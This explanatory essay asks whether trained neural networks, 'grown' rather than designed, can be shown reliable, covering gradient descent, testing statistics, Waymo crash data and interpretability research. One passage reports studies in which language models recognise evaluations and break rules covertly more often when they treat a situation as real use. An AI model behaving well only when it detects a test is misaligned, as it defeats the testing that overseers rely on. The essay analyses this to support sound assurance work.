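# Can systems that are grown rather than designed be trusted to be reliable?

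## What does it mean for a system to be grown rather than designed?

A car is a designed system because its makers chose what each part would do and can say what that is. The engine turns fuel into motion, the transmission passes that motion to the wheels, and the smaller parts inside the engine have equally definite roles. Nobody specified the working parts of a tree, which is a grown system. They came from evolution and biological development, and botanists still don't fully understand how they work after centuries of study. The trained neural networks behind chatbots and image recognisers are also grown in this sense, even though engineers make them and they run on ordinary computers. The engineers specify a process of development, called training, which produces the working parts.

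People have long relied on grown things such as horses and wheat. They now also give trained networks work that conventional software or other people used to do. To judge whether being grown affects how far people can depend on such a system, one needs a fairly exact picture of what training does.

### How a network comes by its weights

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a picture or the word fragments (called tokens) of a text, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, has billions of them. The code that does the multiplying is short and general, so what a network can do depends mostly on the values of its weights.

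Training sets the values of the weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), which condenses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the process in simple terms. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless. An automatic procedure then feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly according to whether it raised or lowered the probability of that answer. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become good.

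The shifting follows a rule known as gradient descent. Developers first write down an objective, usually a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, called the loss. For a language model in the first phase of its training, the loss on one example is *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If *p* was 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; had it been 0.25, the loss would have been about 1.39. Calculus then supplies a slope for every weight *w*, written ∂*L*/∂*w*, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Each weight takes a small step down its own slope:

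*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the learning rate, a small number that the developers pick. The procedure then repeats with the next batch of examples.

Gradient descent is one of a family of methods that improve a system through repeated changes. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* illustrates the family with a method for learning noughts and crosses. The method starts with a random strategy, changes a few moves at random, keeps the new version if it beats the old one, and repeats. Gradient descent relies less on chance, because the slopes give a direction for changing all the weights at once. But both methods keep a change because it improves the score, regardless of why it does so or whether a person could understand the result.

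Training a commercial chatbot begins with predicting the next token. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a conversation with Mounk, Soares describes later phases in which developers train the model towards outputs that people approve of and towards written reasoning that ends in a solved problem. The objective changes from phase to phase, but automatic adjustment still sets the weights.

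In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that developers set the basic architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. They also choose the objective. They do not choose the procedures that the finished weights encode, and nobody at these companies writes a grammar module. Yet a network trained only to predict words becomes sensitive to whether a sentence is grammatical, whether the event it describes is plausible, and even what a character in a story knows. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott gives these examples in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* and separates two gaps in what people know about such a system: why training for word prediction brings these other abilities, and how the weights produce them, even though anyone with access to the weights can read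 every value and follow every multiplication.

Some researchers deny that there is much of a gap. Trott reports that a reviewer criticised one of his manuscripts, saying that the workings of language models were already more or less known. Part of this dispute is about what "know" refers to. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the readable code in an AI project is the machinery that adjusts the numbers, and that the AI is the numbers. An engineer who hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI may think the claim is about the adjusting machinery, which engineers understand well, and feel insulted.

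The distinction matters when something goes wrong. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers found the lines of code responsible and rewrote them. Soares says that when a chatbot threatened a journalist, its makers had no comparable line to look for.

### Search and design

Writers on AI safety use the terms "search" and "design" for these two ways of making a working artefact.

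On this account, design alternates between construction and factorisation. In construction, an engineer puts available materials together until something works. In factorisation, the engineer rearranges the result into pieces that a person can describe briefly and truthfully. Suppose a programmer has written some tangled code that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. She moves it into a separate function and describes it in one sentence: "Given a curve and a starting point, this returns the minimum." She can then use the function to build other things without thinking about how it works inside.

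The brick and its sentence together make an *abstraction layer*, which is an artefact paired with a simple and accurate account of it. The account is simple if a person can easily grasp it with the concepts they already have. It is accurate if someone who treats the artefact as if it were that simple will not be harmed or surprised. An account can be simple without being accurate. For example, a programmer who gets the error "403 Forbidden" from an online service will normally assume that he lacks permission, because that is what the code conventionally means. But one cloud service also returned the code for projects that did not exist yet, and a programmer who trusted the convention lost time on his login settings before discovering his mistake through experiments.

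When people design a system, they develop an explanation of how it works as they build it. This gives them an advantage over natural scientists, who study things that already exist and may have no simple explanation. If nobody can explain how a version of the system works, its designer can reject it, even if it works perfectly well.

Search means stating an objective, generating candidates, and keeping whatever scores best. It builds a system without factoring it into separate parts. The argument that this yields tangled results is that very few of the programs that would do a given job are tidy, so a process that doesn't reward tidiness will almost certainly produce an untidy one. Even if training began with a tidy network, the next adjustment would probably make it less tidy.

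Training doesn't seem to reward tidy internal structure, but a search process can still produce recognisable parts that nobody specified. Evolution doesn't select for tidiness either, yet animals have bones, muscles, a tube for food with organs attached to it, and much of their control in one place. This may be because the genome's limited capacity favours parts that can be used more than once. We have to examine trained networks to find out how far they contain such parts.

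People can also have a good account of what an artefact does without having one of how it works inside. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is a serviceable abstraction layer, because a programmer can put in a picture and get back a label without thinking about what happens in between. But nobody can take the network apart into smaller abstraction layers the way a mechanic can take apart a car. The search-and-design account also claims that trust in a complex artefact depends on being able to take it apart in this way, and that engineers should therefore try to automate design, but neither claim follows from the definitions alone.

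### The career of a phrase

People compared machines to organisms long before computing. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Machine, organism and language*, notes that philosophers of science have traced this comparison from early modern mechanicism to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. The more specific idea that a machine might acquire its workings through a process its makers could not follow appears in the paper where Alan Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence.

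Turing (1950) suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He called learning a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he thought the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He accepted that learnt processes do not give complete certainty of result, since if they did they could not be unlearnt.

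The wording came later, with a different meaning at first. In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is hard to write, Brooks (1987) attributed the brain's power to its being "grown, not built" and urged programmers to grow software too. His method, which he credited to Harlan Mills, was to get a skeleton program running first, with routines that do nothing, and then fill them in one at a time. Brooks stressed that this requires top-down design. The programmer decides the role of each routine before writing it, so software grown in Brooks's sense is still designed, and is probably better factorised than most.

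In AI, the phrase now has the other meaning. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how neural networks work internally, with saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". He likens developers to gardeners who choose the species and supply water, light and a trellis. Yudkowsky and Soares titled the second chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted", and *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, contrasts modern AI with traditional handcrafted software.

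Trott has mixed feelings about describing systems as "grown". He likes that "grow" is something people do to plants as well as something plants do, so the word leaves room for the engineers. He also thinks it quickly conveys a lack of control. But he objects that it does not convey what people fail to understand, or why. He notes that many things, including dark matter and anaesthesia, are less well understood than a toaster, yet nobody would call them grown. In future he plans to state the gap directly by saying that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but do not always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

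Another difficulty is that most real systems are partly grown and partly designed. Gradient descent took a great deal of engineering. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, also from the book's website, warns that a programmer who simply tried it from the description would soon run into an error, and that some insights that look simple afterwards took decades to find. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the product included a router that sent hard questions to a stronger model and easy ones to a weaker model. OpenAI chose the router's role and can state it, whatever method the router uses to judge difficulty, but the models behind it are grown. Conventional software that programmers have patched for years, with no time to tidy it, can also become nearly as hard to follow as anything that search produces. Turing's experimenter combined search with design, because when he found the cause of a weakness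 he could choose a change likely to cure it.

Whether a system was grown or designed is easier to judge part by part, by asking how each part came to work. An engineer sizes a bridge girder by calculating the load it must carry, while training adjusts a language model's weights to lower the loss. Many parts are shaped in both ways, because engineers also test their designs and revise the ones that fail, so "grown" is a matter of degree.

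### Reliability, and three grounds for expecting it

Reliability is the probability that a system works correctly over a stated range of conditions and length of use. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, and each use is independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The failure rate may also change under different conditions.

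Predictability is how well people can say in advance where a system will succeed, fail or behave differently. It is distinct from reliability, and a system can have one without the other. A clock that gains exactly five minutes a day is unreliable, but an owner who knows when it was last set can work out the correct time. A translation program that garbles one sentence in ten thousand is reliable for most purposes, but if the garbled sentences have nothing visible in common, nobody can predict which one will be next.

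Engineers also distinguish a failure, a departure from specified or expected behaviour, from a fault, the defect that causes it. The two-digit year was a fault that was in programs for decades before it could cause most of the failures people feared. The distinction is somewhat harder to apply to grown systems. Their inner parts have no specification to depart from, so people can often recognise a failure without being able to identify the fault.

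Assurance means justifying a claim that a system's failures will stay below a stated rate. A system may be highly reliable even if nobody can show that it is, but a decision about whether to use it depends on what can be shown. Three kinds of evidence can support such a claim.

A *track record* is evidence from observed behaviour, in tests or in use. A riding school puts beginners on an old mare because she has carried hundreds of them and never bolted, even though nobody at the school could explain her nervous system.

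*Causal understanding* is knowing how a system's present parts produce its behaviour, well enough to predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried. For example, the programmers who dealt with the two-digit year could predict years ahead what a payroll program would do on 1 January 2000, because they could read how it handled dates.

A system's *developmental history* is how it came to be. For a network, this means its data, its objective, its random starting point, and the order of training and selection. Trott points out that the makers of some open models publish the training data, ideally along with the order in which it was used. Someone who learns from such a record that the data contained almost no Finnish has reason to expect the model to be poor at Finnish, even before testing it in that language or inspecting its weights.

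The maker of a toaster normally knows how it works, how it was made and how it behaves. The teacher of Turing's learning machine has watched its behaviour and knows how it was taught, but has little idea how it works. A member of the public who uses a commercial chatbot usually knows less than the teacher, because the company keeps the weights and the details of training private, and the user can only observe how the chatbot behaves.

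## How much confidence can testing alone give?

Someone who can only observe a system's behavior has to judge its reliability from how many times it was used and how many times it failed. Engineers call this black-box testing because the tester compares outputs with inputs without looking inside the system. The same statistics apply to grown and designed systems, and they set fairly exact limits on what a track record can establish.

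### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* must choose *n* so large that a system as bad as *p* would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

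The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 2,995 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of uses required rises to about 4.7/*p*, provided that nobody alters the system during the test.

The 95 per cent here is a property of the test, which would expose a system as bad as *p* 19 times out of 20. It is not the probability that this particular system will work tomorrow. To get that, one needs a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. A common way to represent ignorance is the uniform prior, on which every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* clean trials the low values have gained weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that the next *m* trials are also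 clean is

∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this is about one half. So a system that has worked 1,000 times in a row has roughly even odds of working the next 1,000 times, and about one chance in 11 of working the next 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, get the same answer for systems that run continuously. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of a further period *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

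### One failure in a billion hours

These limits matter little for a photo sorter but a great deal for aircraft, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not occur in the combined working life of all aircraft of one type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no higher than about one per billion hours.

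The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets it would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But a tester with no other information would need a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance that the next billion would also be free of failures. Running day and night, a single copy would take about 115,000 years to complete those hours, and 1,000 copies would take more than a century. Meeting the 95 per cent standard would take three times as long.

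In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA for a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They add that engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

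Developers repair the faults that testing reveals, so the program gets more reliable as testing goes on, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures come to light first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, its estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and total testing time was about 22 times that mean. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time was now 70 times the mean. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program, very generously assuming that it would hold all the way down to the required failure rate. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take some 340,000 years.

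Some systems can process test inputs much faster than real use would supply them. Butler and Finelli found that a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could in theory be tested to the aviation level in 16 days. Similarly, a company can run many copies of a language model in parallel and collect three million answers, enough in principle to support a claim of one failure in a million. But a person or another program has to decide whether each answer is right, and the prompts have to resemble those that users will send.

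### Adding what people already believe

Aircraft do fly with software that meets the target, as far as anyone can tell from their safety record. Their makers began with good reasons to think the software had no serious faults, and supported that belief with a feasible amount of testing rather than 115,000 years of it.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to do this calculation without claiming to know too much. An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 95 per cent confident that there are no faults". The method takes that statement and fills in everything else as unfavourably as it can. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the fact that a system without faults never fails. Let *θ* be the confidence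 that there are none, and *q* the failure rate if there are some. The chance of surviving *m* uses is then

*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ᵐ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, but the first stays where it is. Confidence that there are no faults therefore lasts for any length of use, unlike confidence that failures are merely rare. After *n* clean trials, the chance of surviving *m* more becomes

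[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know *q*, so the method uses the value that makes this fraction smallest. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove where that worst value lies for a broad class of partly stated priors. It is somewhere in the middle, because a fault that causes frequent failures would have shown up in the test, and one that almost never causes failures will probably not matter in use either.

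For example, a system might be judged 95 per cent likely to be free of faults, pass 1,000 trials without a failure, and then be used 10,000 times. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 4,100 uses. Such a fault would go undetected 78 per cent of the time, so passing the test lowers the chance that the system is faulty only from 5 per cent to just under 4. If the fault is there, it has a 91 per cent chance of causing a failure in the next 10,000 uses, which makes the overall chance of a failure 3.6 per cent.

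The same calculation for other starting points gives these chances of at least one failure. The figures for the uniform prior are its predictions, and the rest are upper limits.

| Belief before the test | Long use, no test | Next *n* uses after *n* clean trials | Next 10*n* uses after *n* clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% confident of no faults | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 95% confident of no faults | 5% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
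| 50% confident of no faults | 50% | 17% | 40% |
| Uniform prior | nearly 100% | 50% | 91% |

The prior affects the limit more than the test does. With a 95 per cent prior, the test lowers the limit for the longer period from 5 per cent to 3.6, whereas raising the prior from 50 to 95 per cent lowers it from 40 to 3.6. A tester with a uniform prior could also reach 3.6 per cent, but only with a clean test about 27 times as long as the planned use. That is some 270 times as long as the test the assessor with the 95 per cent prior needed, which was one tenth as long as the planned use.

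Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with gradual deployment, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft type must be trusted for perhaps a billion hours in all, but for only about 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are flying. A 10,000-hour test and a strong prior give enough confidence for that year, and a year without a failure then supports flying a larger fleet. They report that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and they agree that it needs justified prior confidence. With a uniform prior, 10,000 failure-free hours give only one chance in 100,000 of reaching the billionth hour without a failure. They also agree with Koopman that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones.

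For a designed system, the prior comes from examining the design. Engineers check that the specification would meet the requirements, that the program does what the specification states, and that any code serving neither purpose is harmless. These checks provide confidence that faults are absent. Rushby and colleagues note that nobody expects them to find faults in the most critical software, since finding some would cast doubt on the whole process.

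In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify a prior strong enough for the most demanding reliability targets. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a development method and sees it produce ten successful products out of ten should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Success here would have to mean actually achieving the extreme reliability in question, and few products have run long enough to show that. Littlewood and Strigini add that a mathematical proof of correctness applies to a description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The 95 per cent in the table is therefore an illustration. A designer would have to justify it, but could at least use the design to do so.

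### What a prior for a grown system could rest on

It is hard to see how the builder of a large trained network could claim even 50 per cent confidence that it has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that simple protection software may have no faults, but rules this out for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view of machine learning in general, because developers arrive at the system's behaviour by experiment and do not understand its inner workings well enough to justify confidence in it. Both therefore prefer to put simpler guards around such components.

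*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, uses a weaker prior. It replaces "no faults" with a bound on the failure rate, for example 80 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. This is much more reasonable to believe about a trained network. But rare failures still accumulate with use, so this prior can't support indefinite confidence that the system won't fail.

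The size of the bound matters a great deal. Suppose that an assessor is already 95 per cent confident that a network fails less than once in 10,000 uses. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses could still be as high as 65 per cent. If the bound is one in a million instead, the figure falls to 4.6 per cent, which is nearly as good as if the assessor were confident that the network had no faults. But supporting that bound at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take three million clean trials, and another 1,000 would then add very little. The assessor's prior confidence is therefore useful only if it rests on something other than the same kind of testing.

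*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists experience with similar systems among the kinds of evidence that conservative Bayesian inference can use. People often rely on such experience with grown things. Someone buying a young horse knows how millions of other horses have behaved, and a foal will differ from its parents only within familiar limits. Littlewood and Strigini object that the argument works only if the new item belongs to the same population as the earlier ones, and that no good measure of similarity exists for software. This problem seems to me worse for trained networks than for most software, because developers may change the data, the objective and the size of the network all at once.

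Updates raise the same difficulty. When programmers repair a fault in conventional software, they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. But programmers can limit the repair to a few lines. Further training can change every weight in a network, so the old version's record is evidence about the new version only if we assume the new one is at least as good.

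### Driving 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. Driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone.

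Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a taxi service. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter. A commercial fleet of some 4,000 cars took a few years to cover a distance that had looked out of reach for a test programme. But much of the evidence therefore came from commercial use, with passengers on board and other people on the road.

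Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 55, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. An earlier peer-reviewed paper covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo reports that it found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at junctions.

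The company calculated these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has independently studied 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that the institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, though in Austin the cars' overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

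Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the average human-driven car may be old and its driver distracted, so comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters more for deciding who deserves credit than for pedestrians' safety. Waymo's cars still seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate.

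Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the 95 per cent standard requires. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a more ambitious target of one death per billion miles. Demonstrating it would require three billion miles without a death, which would take 15 years at 50 million miles a quarter, and the software would change many times in that period.

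Crash counts can also miss a fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, and had continued to do so after a first software update. Waymo then recalled the software. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, through individual haste or inattention, but cars in a fleet share software and so tend to make the same mistakes. As long as no car hit a child, the fault would not appear in the injury statistics, however many miles they covered.

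### When the future stops resembling the test

All the formulas above assume that later trials will be like earlier ones. This is true only if testers draw their cases from the operational profile, the mix of situations that a system encounters in use, and the profile then stays the same.

Suppose a car fails once per million miles on dry roads and once per thousand on snow. In a city where snow covers 1 per cent of the miles, it will fail about 11 times per million miles. In a city with 20 per cent snow, the same car will fail about 200 times per million. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's figures come from places where it hardly ever snows and exclude motorways. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for assessing machine-learning components, estimates a failure probability for each kind of situation separately, so that an assessor can recalculate the overall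 rate when the mix changes, though this works only for situations that somebody thought to list.

Trials may also not be independent. A thousand drives down the same street provide less evidence than a thousand drives down different streets. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably.

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Engineers had written that rule, so investigators could look for it in the code. A trained network could learn a similar dependence on test conditions without anyone intending it, because tests often have features that ordinary use lacks, such as tidy wording or an unlikely dilemma.

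If a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and never fails on those, only the other (1 − *r*)*n* trials give information about its behaviour in use. The number of clean trials needed therefore rises from 3/*p* to 3/[*p*(1 − *r*)]. Testers need ten times as many trials if the model recognises nine tests in ten, and no number is enough if it recognises all of them. They can't tell from a clean record which of these cases they are in.

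Language models can recognise tests to some extent. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Being able to tell the two apart when asked need not affect how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) looked for such an effect by altering how far a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it did not.

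Records from ordinary use, such as Waymo's mileage, largely avoid this problem because there is no separate test for the system to recognise. But such records take time to build up, and people have to depend on the system in the meantime.

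## What does understanding the mechanism add, and how much of it do we have?

Before a designed system is tested, confidence in it usually comes from knowing how it works. According to the search-and-design account, we generally need this knowledge to be confident in a complex artefact, though tests alone may be enough for a simple one. Programmers follow this rule when they read borrowed code before using it. The American aviation regulator follows it by approving new aircraft based on both tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem.

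### Sorting numbers

Suppose someone needs software that sorts lists of whole numbers in ascending order, and a single wrong answer will kill people. She could train a network to do it. The task suits training well because she can generate as many examples as she likes and knows the right answer to each. The trained network passes every test she gives it.

There are 10³⁰ possible lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 999. A computer checking a million of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a millionth of the total. A tester doesn't need to check them all, because a random sample can put an upper limit on the likely failure rate for lists of this kind. But every set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the sample gives no such limit for lists that are longer or contain larger numbers.

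She could instead write a short program that repeatedly moves the smallest number left in the input to the end of the output until the input is empty. At the start the output is empty, so it is in order and no number in it is larger than any number still in the input. Each move keeps both facts true, because the number moved is at least as large as everything already in the output and no larger than anything left in the input. So when the input runs out, the output contains all the numbers in order.

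This proof holds for lists of any length, even a million numbers when she has never tested more than a hundred, provided the computer has room for the list and compares numbers correctly. To get the same assurance about the network, she would have to work out what each piece of it does, write that down as a procedure, prove that the procedure sorts, and show that the weights carry it out. If she managed all this, it would no longer matter that the network came from training.

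Sorting is an unusually favourable case, because people can state exactly what a correct answer is. They mostly train networks for tasks where they can't do this, such as telling cats from dogs in pictures. Even a complete account of the mechanism could only let them predict how the network will label a picture. They could not use it to prove that the network is always right, because nobody has written down what "right" means for every picture.

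### Checking the parts separately

The proof about the sorting program fits in a paragraph, but commercial programs can have millions of lines. Engineers cope with them through compositionality, which means that they can work out what a whole system does from what its parts do and how they fit together, without looking inside the parts again. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, describes this as a central property of formal software engineering.

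Suppose one part of a payroll program calculates tax and another converts currencies, and each has 1,000 kinds of input. Testing them separately takes 2,000 cases, while testing every combination takes a million. Engineers can rely on the separate tests only if the parts affect each other solely through the values they pass.

Boiten argues that neural networks lack this property. The entire network takes part in every computation, so it has no parts that testers can check separately. Testers also have no good measure of how much of the system their tests have exercised, whereas in an ordinary program they can record which lines ran. He concludes that using current AI systems for serious purposes is irresponsible, except in roles where something else can reliably catch their errors and in fields such as weather forecasting, where people expect only probabilities.

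He also claims that these networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do. This goes too far, because researchers have found parts with recognisable functions in many networks. But an engineer who reuses a tax module can rely on a statement of what it does with every permitted input, and nobody can yet give one for a part of a large language model.

### A network small enough to read

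Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computations. One of its most complete results explains how a small network adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because the count starts again after 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on some of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learnt to answer the others too. They published their explanation in 2023.

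The network places each number on a circle. It represents the number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Its middle layers then combine the two numbers in the sum using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

This is the same as turning through one angle and then the other. A full turn ends where it began, so the count restarts after 113 without an extra step. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is at its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

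With one value of *k*, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the next-best answer. If *k* is 1, the right answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of *k*. If *k* is 40, for example, 38 scores −0.61, so its total is well below 37's.

The researchers found these waves in the weights and tested their explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting the few values of *k* that the network relied on ruined its answers, while deleting the others did no harm. They also tracked how the mechanism formed during training.

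This is full causal understanding, but it adds little reason to rely on this network, because a computer can test all 12,769 sums in a moment. Understanding would help far more with a system that has too many possible inputs to test.

Explanations of small networks can also turn out to be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the case of networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes clock addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of these networks in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that included them.

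### Following one answer through a large model

A single neuron in a large language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This makes neurons poor units for explanation. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by building a more readable stand-in for part of the model.

They train the stand-in to reproduce the outputs of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that do much of the calculation within each layer. The stand-in uses a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People or language models label each feature based on the text that activates it. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one, and remove the weak connections. This leaves a diagram of the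 route from the prompt to the next token.

Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". Researchers can test this account by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model. If the account is right, the answer should change to Sacramento.

The method's developers estimated that its diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes. Each diagram covers one token of one answer. The calculation holds the model's attention patterns fixed, which control how information moves between words, so the diagram does not explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Barez and colleagues add that training the stand-in for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands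 of hours of processor time, and the most capable models are far larger.

### The words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way of reading its Claude models. It measures how a small change to the model's internal activity at one point would affect what the model goes on to say. Let *h*ₗ,ₜ stand for the numbers that the model holds after layer *l* at token *t*. The researchers calculate

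*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final,ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ

where *t*′ is the same token or a later one, and the average runs over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Applying *J*ₗ to the activity at one moment produces a ranked list of words that this activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers replaced a model's internal pattern for one word with the pattern for another. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" appears partway through its processing. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that several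 processes use the same representation.

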